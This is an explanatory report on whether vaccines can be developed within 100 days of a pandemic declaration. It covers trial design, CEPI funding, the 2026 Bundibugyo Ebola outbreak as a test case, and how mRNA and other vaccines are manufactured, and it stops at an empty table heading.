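The next 60 days allow time for only one dose. Recruitment would take a week or two. Investigators would then wait at least two weeks for immunity to develop and about three more for people to become infected, fall ill and in some cases reach hospital. Analysis would take the last week. A second injection three or four weeks after the first would not fit this timetable, and both mRNA vaccines authorised in 2020 needed two doses. Developers would need a vaccine that works after one dose, or an early blood marker that predicts the effect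 of the second.

For the last 10 days to be enough, regulators would have to review the data as they arrived and agree beforehand on what they would accept. CEPI describes how the timetable lengthens when developers know less about the virus or need two doses:

| Total time | Early trials | Phase 3 | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Existing data replace them | One dose, about 8 weeks, or none before use in high-risk groups | 1–2 weeks |
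| 150–180 days | Combined Phase 1 and 2, 7–8 weeks | One dose, about 8 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| 200–230 days | Combined Phase 1 and 2, 7–8 weeks | Two doses, 15–16 weeks | About 3 weeks |

The first row applies only to a virus from a well-prepared family, with a vaccine on a familiar platform. For a virus from an unprepared family, developers would have to find the right target and dose during the outbreak. CEPI puts the upper end of its range at more than 300 days, so a vaccine could still take about as long as it did for COVID-19.

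### What anyone could know by day 100

A large trial could show within 60 days that a vaccine prevents illness, but only in an intense epidemic. Suppose 15,000 people receive the vaccine, 15,000 receive a placebo, and investigators count cases for three weeks. At the infection rate in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, about 63 people in the placebo group would fall ill. If the vaccine were 80% effective, about 13 people in the vaccine group would fall ill, which is a convincing difference. At a tenth of that infection rate, there would be about six cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group, too few to rely on.

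For this reason, CEPI's fastest route usually relies on the immune response instead. This is much safer if researchers have a correlate of protection. They normally find one by measuring antibodies in participants in an efficacy trial and comparing those who later fall ill with those who stay well. For COVID-19, they could do this only in 2021, after vaccination had begun.

For a new virus, they would have to borrow a correlate from a related virus or estimate one from animals, a method called immunobridging. For example, they might find the antibody level at which most vaccinated monkeys survive exposure, then check how many vaccinated people reach it. The inference fails if the disease works differently in monkeys, or if protection depends on a part of the immune system that the test doesn't measure.

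Whether to use a vaccine on such evidence depends on who would receive it. Let *p* be a person's chance of infection over the next few months, *f* the chance that infection would kill them, and *e* the expected protection against death, averaged over the possibility that the vaccine doesn't work at all. If *h* is the chance that the vaccine itself kills them, vaccination reduces their risk of death when

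*e × p × f > h*.

An 80-year-old in a badly affected city might have a 5% chance of infection and a 10% chance of dying if infected. Even if the expected protection is only 50%, vaccination would prevent about one death per 400 such people. A trial in which 3,000 people received the vaccine and none died from it would rule out, with 95% confidence, a fatal harm more common than about one in 1,000, so the 80-year-old should probably take the vaccine. For a healthy 20-year-old with the same chance of infection but a one in 10,000 chance of dying if infected, the benefit falls to one death prevented per 400,000 people, and a trial of that size provides almost no information about harms that rare.

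This argument assumes that the trial included enough old people, and Valneva's chikungunya vaccine shows why that matters. The FDA approved it in 2023 based on the antibodies it produced, because chikungunya outbreaks are too unpredictable for an ordinary efficacy trial. CEPI had cited this arrangement as a precedent for the 100-day plan. In August 2025, the FDA suspended the vaccine's licence after serious side effects, mostly in people over 65, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. The main trial had included only a few hundred people of that age. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, so this is poor evidence about mRNA vaccines. But a 100-day programme would often give its first doses to the elderly, and it would have even less time to test the vaccine in them.

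China authorised Sinopharm's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on 22 July 2020, 193 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Russia authorised its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, after 213 days. Both countries relied on safety and immune data alone, and CEPI found no evident harm from these early approvals. Dropping the requirement for a Phase 3 result saved several months, but both vaccines still took about twice as long as the 100-day target.

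### How many lives it might save

CEPI commissioned the best-known estimate of the mission's value from modellers at Imperial College London. According to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, safe and effective vaccines available by April 2020 could have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, including 4.8 million in lower-middle-income countries. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years.

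Gregory Barnsley and colleagues published the model in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024. They took an existing model of how COVID-19 spread, fitted to excess deaths, and reran the pandemic with earlier vaccination. In the main scenario, every country kept its lockdowns and other restrictions as they had been. The estimate rose to 11 million deaths prevented when the modellers also removed limits on manufacturing and assumed stronger health systems, which sped up vaccination. When they let countries lift restrictions earlier as vaccination progressed, the estimate fell to 5.8 million, but countries spent a combined 12,600 fewer days under restrictions.

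The last scenario is probably the most realistic, since few governments would have kept schools and businesses closed for as long once a vaccine was in use. It still assumes that the vaccine works and that people accept it. Someone choosing a vaccine candidate in April 2020 might have chosen CureVac's, which later proved only 48% effective.

All the scenarios also depend on having doses to give. Pfizer and Moderna were only beginning to expand production in May 2020, so very little vaccine would have been available if one had been authorised that April. Much of the 8.3 million therefore depends on factories that did not exist at the time. The 11 million figure gives some idea of how many more lives extra manufacturing and delivery could save, but the model doesn't show how few lives early authorisation would have saved without early production.

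Both the model and the case counts from 2020 support the argument for speed. CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) reports just over 2 million recorded cases worldwide in April 2020 and almost 70 million by December. Testing was scarce in April, so the true number was far higher, but vaccinating health workers and the elderly then would have protected many people before their first exposure.

### Progress since 2021

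In January 2026, almost five years after CEPI announced the 100-day target, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded that it was "not yet achievable in many areas". The Secretariat's scorecard tracks 13 diseases chosen to represent the virus families that most worry WHO. In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other diseases, excluding two that were new to the scorecard.

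Vaccines are further along than treatments or tests. Over the year, ten vaccine candidates entered Phase 1 and eight moved into Phase 2, although five of those eight were for COVID-19. Only one, against mpox, reached Phase 3. For Hantaan virus, which rodents carry and which can cause kidney failure, the secretariat found seven vaccines in laboratory development and none in active human trials. It found no new widely accepted correlate of protection.

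Clinical trial capacity is also uneven. South Africa hosted 407 of the African trials that the secretariat counted for these diseases between 2020 and 2025, about two-fifths of the total. Kenya hosted 107, but Kenyan institutions led only five of them. Much of the capacity therefore depends on foreign decisions and budgets, although foreign leadership does not make a trial slower, and busy sites are useful in an emergency whoever runs them.

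Funding for platforms and other tools that work against many diseases rose by 21% in 2024, with the largest growth in vaccine platforms. Nine African drug regulators have reached the third of WHO's four maturity levels, and Rwanda has written the mission into its national pandemic plan. But the scorecard counts money, products and candidates, which don't show how many days a real response would take.

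It's hard to estimate from this record how long these defences take to build, because the work was never fully funded. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) quotes Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral developer READDI, calling preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem". That is plausible for volunteer registries, agreed protocols and many of the prototypes. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, similarly argue for taking vaccine libraries through early trials, keeping factories in use and arranging finance before an outbreak.

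Lack of money is a less plausible explanation for the missing correlates of protection. CEPI attributes their absence to gaps in immunological knowledge, and researchers often need an outbreak to test them. More money would not have made the main trials of a Nipah or Marburg vaccine easy to run in a year with few cases.

An emergency programme could build the library faster than the pace of the past five years. Moderna had its first Phase 1 results 128 days after the release of the COVID-19 sequence, although it was drawing on years of coronavirus research. Doing the same for dozens of prototypes at once would require more laboratories, animals and experienced trial staff than anyone keeps in reserve. A reasonable guess is that most of the library would take a few years of steady, well-funded work, though nobody can predict how long the immunology will take.

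### Who pays

The United States provided most of the research funding for many of these diseases. In 2024, its government supplied 55% of the funding for COVID-19, 97% for Lassa fever and practically all for Marburg, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. In 2025, the US government closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of research centres looking for antiviral drugs. That August, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) ended 22 mRNA projects, which the government valued at $500 million. The secretariat thinks this figure was probably the contracts' maximum value, so the loss may have been smaller. Britain, France and Germany also announced cuts to global health spending.

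Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said the government would support other platforms. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months and weakened as new variants appeared. Protection against severe illness, which matters more in a pandemic, held up much better. The decision is particularly damaging to the 100-day target because mRNA is the platform that CEPI thinks could deliver a first batch in five weeks.

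Bird flu is the clearest example of the damage and of how others have tried to repair it. The H5N1 virus has spread through American poultry and dairy cattle and has occasionally infected people. Research funding for it was only about $50 million in 2024, similar to the sums spent on SARS and MERS before COVID-19. In May 2025, the US government cancelled contracts worth up to $766 million that supported Moderna's development of an mRNA vaccine against H5 flu. That December, CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million towards a Phase 3 trial. This kept the vaccine in development, but the cancelled contracts were much larger and had covered more than one trial.

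CEPI cannot replace the United States for long. Its previous five-year plan called for $3.5 billion, but donors pledged only about $1.5 billion at a summit in London in March 2022. Its plan for 2027 to 2031 costs $3.6 billion, of which it is seeking $2.5 billion. The amount sought averages about $500 million a year, roughly the stated value of the mRNA projects that BARDA ended in a single month. CEPI says the new plan should turn the mission into "an operational reality", which implies that it is not one yet.

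### Whether 100 days is the right target

Some critics think speed is the wrong measure of success. Els Torreele, a researcher on access to medicines, and colleagues have argued that countries in the regions where epidemics begin should be able to develop and make what they need there, without depending on a few companies and rich donors. The COVID-19 record supports them. In September 2021, nine months after the first vaccine was authorised, only about 3% of people in Africa were fully vaccinated, according to McKinsey. If the first doses had arrived in April 2020 and rich countries had bought them all, those countries would only have had a longer lead in vaccination.

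CEPI replies that scarcity causes inequity, so faster development should help by ending the shortage sooner and keeping the outbreak smaller. This argument is convincing only if production speeds up too. CEPI acknowledges in its plan that faster development could make unequal access worse, and it calls for regional factories and money for purchases from the first day.

Other objections concern feasibility. Half of the people CEPI interviewed worked for vaccine developers, and most of the time savings in the plan are their estimates, not direct observations. The plan also needs many separate steps to fit together almost perfectly. If ten steps each have an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. CEPI compares the change it wants with Formula 1 pit stops, which teams cut from more than a minute to less than two seconds through preparation and practice.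 The comparison works for paperwork and factory changeovers, but practice can't make a volunteer's immune system respond faster.

Authorising a vaccine without proof that it prevents disease could also damage public trust. People may refuse it, and a serious side effect could make them suspicious of other vaccines. CEPI would reserve the fastest route for very dangerous outbreaks and continue the large trials after the first authorisation. It also says that developers should adopt the new approach only once research has removed the most serious safety risks, and that it has not itself fully assessed the trade-offs between safety and efficacy.

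CEPI treats 100 days as the default at the start of an outbreak, when little is known, and expects developers to slow down if the threat proves milder. The best argument for the target is that pursuing it could save many lives even if developers miss it. A COVID-19 vaccine on day 200 would have arrived at the end of July 2020, when countries had recorded about 660,000 deaths, less than half the total by December. Most of the preparation for a 100-day programme would also help one that takes 200 days. But the estimates remain largely theoretical, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warned in January 2026 that systems for starting a rapid response were still "under-tested".

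## What did the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic show about the 100-day target?

On 15 May 2026, four months after that warning, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola in Ituri, a north-eastern province. WHO declared a PHEIC two days later. On 25 August, 100 days after WHO's declaration, two new vaccines had only recently entered Phase 1 trials. By the end of November, the country had confirmed more than 12,000 cases and 6,000 deaths, and no regulator had authorised a vaccine against the Bundibugyo virus.

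### The virus and the vaccine that already existed

Ebola spreads through the bodily fluids of people who are ill or have recently died. Four known viruses cause it in humans, and the one formerly called Zaire ebolavirus has caused most outbreaks, including the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. Bundibugyo virus, first identified in 2007, had caused only two outbreaks before 2026, so researchers had concentrated on the Zaire virus, according to *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) from Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries.

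Ervebo, a single-dose vaccine from the drug company MSD, works well against the Zaire virus. It uses a weakened livestock virus to show the immune system the Zaire virus's surface protein. Bundibugyo virus has a different version of that protein, and antibodies against one version may not stop the other. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) called the few animal studies of cross-protection inconclusive, and there were no efficacy data from people. In May, WHO's advisers did not recommend using Ervebo outside research.

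On 31 July, after seeing new data, a WHO panel recommended testing Ervebo in a Phase 3 trial. Four studies had found that the vaccine produced a low level of antibodies that bind to Bundibugyo virus, according to Clinical Trials Arena. This was weak evidence of protection, because an antibody can bind to a virus without blocking it. The panel had no safety concerns, and a stockpile already existed, but the panel warned that the vaccine might prevent deaths better than it prevented illness or spread. The stockpile's managers then released 20,000 doses for the trial and 50,000 for health workers and others on the front line, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026).

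The focus on the Zaire virus also slowed diagnosis. GeneXpert, the machine that Ebola teams normally use in the field, detects the Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. The provincial laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, used it on early samples and got negative results. The same samples tested positive on a test for the whole virus family. IPPS concluded that this had substantially delayed confirming and isolating cases.

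It is unclear how long the virus had been spreading by then. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) estimates that less than two weeks passed between the first case and the first report to WHO, compared with three months in West Africa. That looks too short. In past Ebola epidemics, successive generations of cases were about two weeks apart. If the first person fell ill in late April, the 515 cases that the DRC had confirmed by 6 June would have arisen in about three generations, with each patient infecting seven or eight others rather than the more typical two. Either the virus jumped from animals several times, some early patients infected unusually many people, or the detection delay was longer than CEPI estimates.

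### The calendar

The days below count from the PHEIC, and the cases are those confirmed in the DRC on the nearest date with a published figure.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | −12 | WHO receives the first reports | |
| 15 May | −2 | The DRC declares an outbreak | |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares a PHEIC | |
| By 31 May | 14 | CEPI has funded three vaccines | 515 (6 June) |
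| 24 July | 68 | Oxford announces the first Phase 1 dose of its vaccine | 2,905 (22 July) |
| 3 August | 78 | First Phase 1 dose of Moderna's vaccine | |
| 25 August | 100 | No authorised vaccine | 5,794 (26 August) |
| 23 October | 159 | An efficacy trial, Tumaini, begins with Ervebo | 9,704 (20 October) |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine enters Tumaini | 12,366 (29 November) |

The June and August counts come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) and its later bulletin, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The July figure rose partly because officials added missing patient records, according to Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026). The last count, from Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026), includes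 6,082 deaths. Only the West African epidemic, with about 28,600 cases, has been larger.

More than half of the confirmed cases and deaths came after day 100, so a vaccine that met the target could still have saved many lives if health workers had been able to get it to the right people.

By the autumn, the epidemic was no longer growing exponentially. WHO's October bulletin reported 487 new cases in the latest complete week, up from 475 three weeks earlier. From then until the end of November, the average was about 470 a week. A steady number of new cases means that each patient infects about one other person, so even a vaccine that prevented a fifth of infections could have made weekly cases fall nationally. However, cases were rising quickly in North Kivu, the province south of Ituri, while the epidemic slowed elsewhere.

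### What was faster than before

CEPI compares the response with those to earlier emergencies by counting from when WHO received the first report. The table below uses the same starting point and adds the later stages.

| Days from the first report to WHO | West African Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a PHEIC | 138 | 30 | 12 |
| To the first Phase 1 dose of a new vaccine | 163 | 76 | 80 |
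| To an efficacy trial of a new vaccine | 316 | 149 | 209 |
| To the first evidence of efficacy | 495 | 314 | None by day 209 |

The alarm came much faster than in either earlier emergency. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland credit preparation for much of the later speed too. CEPI called on six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists within three days of the PHEIC declaration. Within two weeks, it had committed more than $60 million to three vaccines.

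The West African response was faster than the Bundibugyo one if the count starts at the PHEIC. Investigators gave the first Phase 1 dose 25 days after the declaration in 2014, compared with 46 days for COVID-19 and 68 for Bundibugyo. Researchers had been working on vaccines against the Zaire virus for years and already had doses close to ready, but little happened until the world took the epidemic seriously. Most of the improvement since 2014 therefore came from raising the alarm sooner. Regulators were already quick in 2014. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a Phase 1 trial that British regulators approved in four working days.

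The Oxford group offers the closest comparison with COVID-19, because it used the same viral vector both times. It gave the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine 114 days after the first reports from Wuhan and the first dose of its Bundibugyo vaccine after 80. It then took five weeks to begin a Phase 2/3 trial of the COVID-19 vaccine in Britain, where participants lived close to established hospitals and universities, but more than 18 weeks to reach the same step for Bundibugyo. Even its first dose took Moderna longer than in 2020, at 90 days compared with 76.

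In West Africa, the late start nearly prevented anyone from learning whether a vaccine worked. A trial in Liberia began in February 2015, but too few people were still catching Ebola for the trial to measure protection. In July, a separate trial in Guinea produced the first evidence of efficacy, for the vaccine that became Ervebo. European and American regulators approved it only in late 2019, though WHO's advisers had recommended using it in outbreaks from 2016 under special protocols, according to Watson-Jones (2022).

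### Where the time went

The Oxford vaccine took 197 days. The first injection came after 68 days. Running Phase 1 and having WHO's advisers review the results took another 101, and obtaining national approval and adding the vaccine to Tumaini took the last 28.

Manufacturing accounts for little of this. The Serum Institute of India, the Oxford group's partner and one of the world's largest vaccine makers, took 14 days to produce the vaccine substance once it had the materials. It made about 620,000 doses and supplied 4,000 for Phase 1, according to The Straits Times' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. That was in mid-July, and another 140 days passed before anyone in the DRC received a dose.

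Other vaccine platforms were less ready. In May, WHO's advisers had named two leading candidates, the Oxford vaccine and one from IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer. IAVI's vaccine uses the same weakened livestock virus as Ervebo, so it belongs to the only platform with proven efficacy against Ebola, but it had the least manufacturing capacity. By day 100, CEPI was still arranging for another laboratory to take over its production. Moderna, which was not on the advisers' original shortlist, was already testing its vaccine in Canada.

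The 100-day plan assumes that existing data can replace the early trials. The existing data could not do so for Bundibugyo virus, because CEPI found no substantial earlier data from any of its rapid platforms. Researchers had made some early designs and done limited animal tests. The lack of data is discouraging because researchers had worked on other viruses in the family for more than a decade, and few families are better prepared for. A small Phase 1 trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine in 2023 or 2024 would probably have saved much of the 101 days, though nobody had a strong reason to choose this virus over other rare ones.

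Researchers also could not measure immune responses quickly. CEPI's laboratory network had blood tests, chemical supplies and samples from survivors, but it lost time arranging transport and agreements to move the samples across borders. These agreements settle who owns a sample, who may study it and how laboratories will keep it secure, and can also determine whether the country that supplied it benefits from the result. Governments could negotiate these terms before an outbreak.

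Ervebo shows that much of the delay came from organising the trial. The vaccine was already licensed for the Zaire virus, manufacturers had made it in quantity, and hundreds of thousands of people had received it. Even so, WHO's advisers took 75 days from the PHEIC declaration to recommend an efficacy trial, and another 84 days passed before the first injection. On day 100, CEPI and its partners were still writing the protocol and forming the group that would run the trial, and had not yet applied for ethical and regulatory approval.

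The eastern DRC is an exceptionally hard place to run a trial. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that more than 100 militias operate in the region. Armed attacks became more frequent from late October and seriously affected the response, according to WHO statements in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*. But violence can't explain the whole delay. PARTNERS, a randomised trial of treatments, began in July and enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks of the outbreak's declaration, faster than any previous trial of Ebola treatments. Its patients come to treatment centres, which is easier than following healthy people through villages, but it was under way in the same epidemic three months earlier.

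A shortage of money may also have slowed the vaccine trial, although the early vaccine contracts came quickly. At day 100, CEPI needed another $128 million and warned of delays to late-stage testing without it. Donors had paid $333 million of the $518 million that WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) wanted for the wider response. CEPI was asking for funds in the same documents, so it had an interest in emphasising the shortage, and it did not estimate the length of any delay.

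Weak contact tracing made the vaccines harder to test and would make them harder to use, though it did not delay the design of any vaccine. Of the 372 deaths between WHO's bulletins of late September and early October, 264 happened outside treatment centres. A person who dies at home may have infected relatives who are not on any contact list. In December, CityNews' *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reported that new cases were still appearing among people health workers had not been monitoring.

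Starting an efficacy trial sooner would probably not have met the target. If earlier research had settled the dose and the investigators had had a protocol ready, the Oxford vaccine could have gone straight into an efficacy trial on day 68. The Guinea trial took about 130 days to produce its first result. At that pace, the result would have come around day 198, about when the vaccine in fact entered Tumaini. The larger number of cases in the DRC might have shortened the trial, but hardly to the 32 days left before day 100. Authorisation by then would have required regulators to accept antibody and animal data instead, and the blood tests needed for this were not ready either.

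Nguyen had said early in the outbreak that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely, and she called the response "a real-world stress test" of the mission. CEPI still considers the target within reach. The early stages support that view, since two platforms went from little more than a design to human trials in under three months. The later stages support it much less, because they took most of the time and depended on institutions CEPI doesn't control.

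### What the Tumaini trial could establish

Tumaini is a Phase 2/3 trial led by the DRC's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp. It is a platform trial, so investigators can add vaccines without setting up a new trial for each. Moderna's vaccine was due to join shortly after Oxford's, with doses already in the country, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

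The trial uses ring vaccination. When a laboratory confirms a case, the team finds people who have been near the patient and invites them to join the study. These people are much more likely to catch Ebola than the average resident of Ituri, so a ring trial needs far fewer participants than one that recruits from the whole population. Vaccinating them could also interrupt the spread. Pregnant women and children aged 12 and over can take part, as The Straits Times' *Ebola vaccine trial begins in Democratic Republic of Congo* reports, although trials often exclude them.

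Participants can receive the vaccine between one and 21 days after exposure. Some are already infected by then, and a vaccine takes a week or more to protect people, so it may fail in some who might have benefited from an earlier dose. The Guinea trial therefore excluded illness in the first ten days. *The ring vaccination trial*, by the Ebola ça suffit ring vaccination trial consortium, describes how investigators randomly assigned half the rings to immediate vaccination. The other rings were the comparison group until they received the vaccine three weeks later. After day ten, nobody in the immediately vaccinated group fell ill, while 16 people did in the comparison group. Africa CDC's experts recommended modelling the Ervebo trial on this design.

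WHO's science director, Meg Doherty, said the first vaccine in the Tumaini trial, Ervebo, was meant to reduce severe illness and death, and she did not expect it to prevent every infection. She thought results would take several months, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. The vaccines designed for Bundibugyo virus could plausibly do more, by preventing most illness and so reducing the virus's spread.

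A limited benefit would be much harder to detect than a large one. Suppose 2,000 contacts receive a vaccine, a similar 2,000 do not, and 1% of the unvaccinated group fall ill after day ten. That gives 20 cases and, since about half of patients die, 10 deaths. A vaccine that prevents 90% of illness would leave about two cases instead of 20, a convincing difference. A vaccine that halves the risk of death without preventing illness would leave five deaths instead of ten, which could easily happen by chance. To have a good chance of detecting that effect, the trial would need more than 9,000 people in each group, and more still because cases cluster within rings. The 20,000 doses of Ervebo set aside for the trial would be enough to vaccinate a group that size, but finding and following that many contacts would be difficult.

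The case for giving contacts early access to a vaccine is strong. In the example above, an unvaccinated contact has a one in 200 chance of dying, so a vaccine with an expected protection of only 20% would prevent about one death for every 1,000 contacts vaccinated. The rare fatal reactions to the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine suggest that side effects would kill far fewer. The 50,000 doses of Ervebo for front-line workers reflect this reasoning. But vaccinated people may take fewer precautions because they wrongly believe they are safe. Ervebo also often causes a fever, which health workers can mistake for the first sign of Ebola. And if everyone is vaccinated at once, investigators cannot compare vaccinated and unvaccinated contacts to learn whether the vaccine works.

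If the Oxford vaccine succeeds, finding contacts in time should be harder than supplying enough doses. The vaccination rings in Guinea contained about 90 people on average. At 470 new cases a week, vaccinating a ring of that size around each case would take about 42,000 doses a week, so the existing 620,000 would last more than three months. Gavi has agreed to secure up to 1.5 million doses.

### Outbreaks where the doses were waiting

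Earlier outbreaks in Rwanda and Uganda show how fast vaccination can begin when someone has already made the doses.

Marburg virus is related to Ebola and has no licensed vaccine. Rwanda declared an outbreak on 27 September 2024, and the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, sent about 700 doses of an experimental vaccine from its existing supply. Rwanda began vaccinating health workers on 6 October, nine days after the declaration, and more than 1,700 people were eventually vaccinated. The outbreak ended with 66 cases and 15 deaths, an unusually low death rate for Marburg. But there was no unvaccinated comparison group, and good hospital care, isolation and contact tracing alone could explain the outcome.

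Uganda was even faster in 2025. It declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola, on 30 January. Doses of IAVI's experimental vaccine were already in the country, and investigators vaccinated the first people four days later, on 3 February (IAVI, 2025). The first ring contained about 40 people. Ervebo took more than 40 times as long to reach the first participant in the DRC.

Uganda had been much slower in 2022. It declared an outbreak of Sudan virus on 20 September, but the first trial doses did not arrive until December, about 11 weeks later. By then the last known patient had left hospital, according to Popular Science's *Ebola vaccines in African countries successfully produced antibodies in kids and adults* (2022). The trial never vaccinated a ring of contacts. But the effort left the country with doses, a draft protocol and people who had rehearsed the work, which helped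 three years later.

Even then, the 2025 trial did not show whether the vaccine works, because the outbreak ended after 14 confirmed and probable cases, far too few for a comparison. Experimental doses can therefore sit in storage for years without proof that they protect anyone.

Stored doses explain only part of the difference between four days and 159, since Ervebo was also in storage in 2026. Uganda's doses matched the virus, its protocol could start quickly, and its outbreak was centred on the capital, where investigators had a university hospital nearby. The DRC had none of these advantages for Bundibugyo. A reserve of doses saves time only if experts have already agreed when to use them and someone is ready to run the study.

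### What would be different in a respiratory pandemic

Many of the delays in 2026 could recur in a faster epidemic. A new respiratory virus might have a well-studied relative but no usable data on the right vaccine, and routine tests might miss it. Researchers would still have to measure immune responses, move samples between laboratories and agree on a trial protocol. The Serum Institute's first batch took a fortnight, which suggests that a familiar platform can produce clinical doses quickly, but supplying the world would take many more doses.

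Some of the obstacles would probably be smaller in a global pandemic. COVID-19 threatened rich countries directly, and their governments spent billions on vaccines within months, so a $128 million funding gap would be unlikely to hold up a trial. Investigators could choose sites in peaceful countries with many hospitals, and cases would accumulate much faster, as they did for Pfizer and BioNTech in 2020.

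Ring vaccination would not work as well against a virus that spreads like COVID-19. People with Ebola spread it mainly through close contact once they are visibly ill, and symptoms usually take about a week or more to appear after infection. That gives health workers some chance to find contacts before they infect others. COVID-19 often spread before symptoms began, and it spread through the air to strangers whom patients could not name. By the time a laboratory confirmed a case, many contacts had already infected others. A vaccine against such a virus would have to reach large parts of the population.

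Bundibugyo also killed nearly half of confirmed patients, so an unproven vaccine is worth taking for almost anyone in close contact with a patient. Early use would be much harder to justify for a milder disease, such as COVID-19 in young people.

Speed of spread makes the largest difference. Giving the first Phase 1 injection 68 days after the PHEIC was an achievement, given that no clinical-grade vaccine for the virus existed on day 15. But in those 68 days, 1,000 infections that doubled every four days would grow to 131 million if nothing slowed the spread.

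## How long does it take to make enough doses for the world?

Giving the world's 8 billion people two doses of a vaccine each would take 16 billion doses. By the end of 2021, about a year after the first authorisations, manufacturers had made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, a record for a new vaccine in that time. Even at that pace, supplying everyone would take well over a year. Each batch takes weeks to make and test, but most of the delay comes from having too few factories ready at the start.

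### How manufacturers make an mRNA vaccine

Production of an RNA vaccine starts with bacteria that carry a loop of DNA encoding the viral protein. Workers grow the bacteria, extract the loops and cut them open to make a template. Enzymes then copy the template into RNA in a tank without living cells. After purifying the RNA, workers mix it rapidly with four kinds of fatty molecule, which close around it to form lipid nanoparticles. A sterile line fills vials with the vaccine, and laboratories test samples before the company ships the batch.

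| Step | Time per batch | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| DNA template | 9–16 days | Growing bacteria and purifying their DNA |
| RNA synthesis | About 2 days, including lipid particles | Enzymes and modified RNA building blocks |
| Lipid particles | Included above | Mixers and specialised lipids |
| Filling vials | Hours to days | Sterile filling lines |
| Testing and release | About 30 days | Slow tests, such as two weeks of watching for bacterial growth |

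The two-day figure comes from *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines* (Kis, Kontoravdi and colleagues, 2020), which used a computer model of an mRNA factory. A review, *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*, gives about 10 days for production and 40 days for production and release together, so testing and approval take up most of the time.

At first, each batch of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took 110 days and passed through plants in three American states. The company expected to cut this to about 60 days, partly by making the DNA in nine or ten days instead of 16, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer to Halve Production Time for its COVID-19 Vaccine*. A 60-day cycle delivers the first doses about 50 days sooner, but it doesn't necessarily double output. A plant starts new batches while earlier ones are still being tested, so its output depends on the capacity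 of its slowest step.

In the model, the slowest step before filling is forming the lipid particles. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* describes how Pfizer and BioNTech, with no time to develop a larger version of this step, added more equipment of the same size. Materials were also scarce. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* notes that companies that had been making less than a gram of vaccine for trials needed pharmaceutical-grade ingredients for millions or billions of doses. When some lipids ran short, Pfizer began making its own. Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, which Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Expected 2020 COVID-19 Vaccine Production Fell By 50% After Scaleup Delays* attributes to the slow scale-up.

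Filling vials can become the bottleneck in an emergency even if it keeps up in normal times. A company can make bulk vaccine while trials are still running, but it can't fill vials until the trials have determined the dose. The backlog then reaches the filling lines all at once, along with bulk vaccine from every other successful developer.

### Viral vectors, proteins and eggs

Other types of vaccine are usually slower to produce because they need living cells. To make a viral vector, manufacturers grow cells in a series of larger and larger tanks, then infect them with the vector. *Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing* (Kis, Tak and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a single production line would take a median of about 12 months to make a billion doses of a viral vector vaccine and five months for mRNA, not counting the time to set up the plant or test the batches.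 The Serum Institute took only 14 days to make a batch during the 2026 Ebola epidemic because the batch was small, at about 620,000 doses.

Protein vaccines also start with cells, but manufacturers have to purify the protein and show that it is the same in every batch. Novavax reported about 90% efficacy for its COVID-19 protein vaccine in June 2021. Manufacturing problems helped delay the vaccine's US authorisation until July 2022.

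Most influenza vaccine still comes from virus grown in hens' eggs, with roughly one dose per egg. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic is a useful baseline for this older method because companies already had licensed factories and a familiar vaccine. The FDA treated the new version as a change of strain, so nobody had to wait for a large efficacy trial. Even so, American scientists identified the virus in mid-April, and vaccination in the United States did not begin until 5 October, about 170 days later.

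The virus grew poorly in eggs at first. That summer, the US government expected about 120 million doses by mid-October, but it had fewer than 30 million at the end of that month, when the autumn wave was near its peak. WHO's donation programme delivered its first doses to poorer countries in January 2010.

### What manufacturers achieved in 2021

COVID-19 vaccine production grew much faster, though estimates of the total differ slightly.

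| Date | Doses made | Doses given |
|---|---|---|
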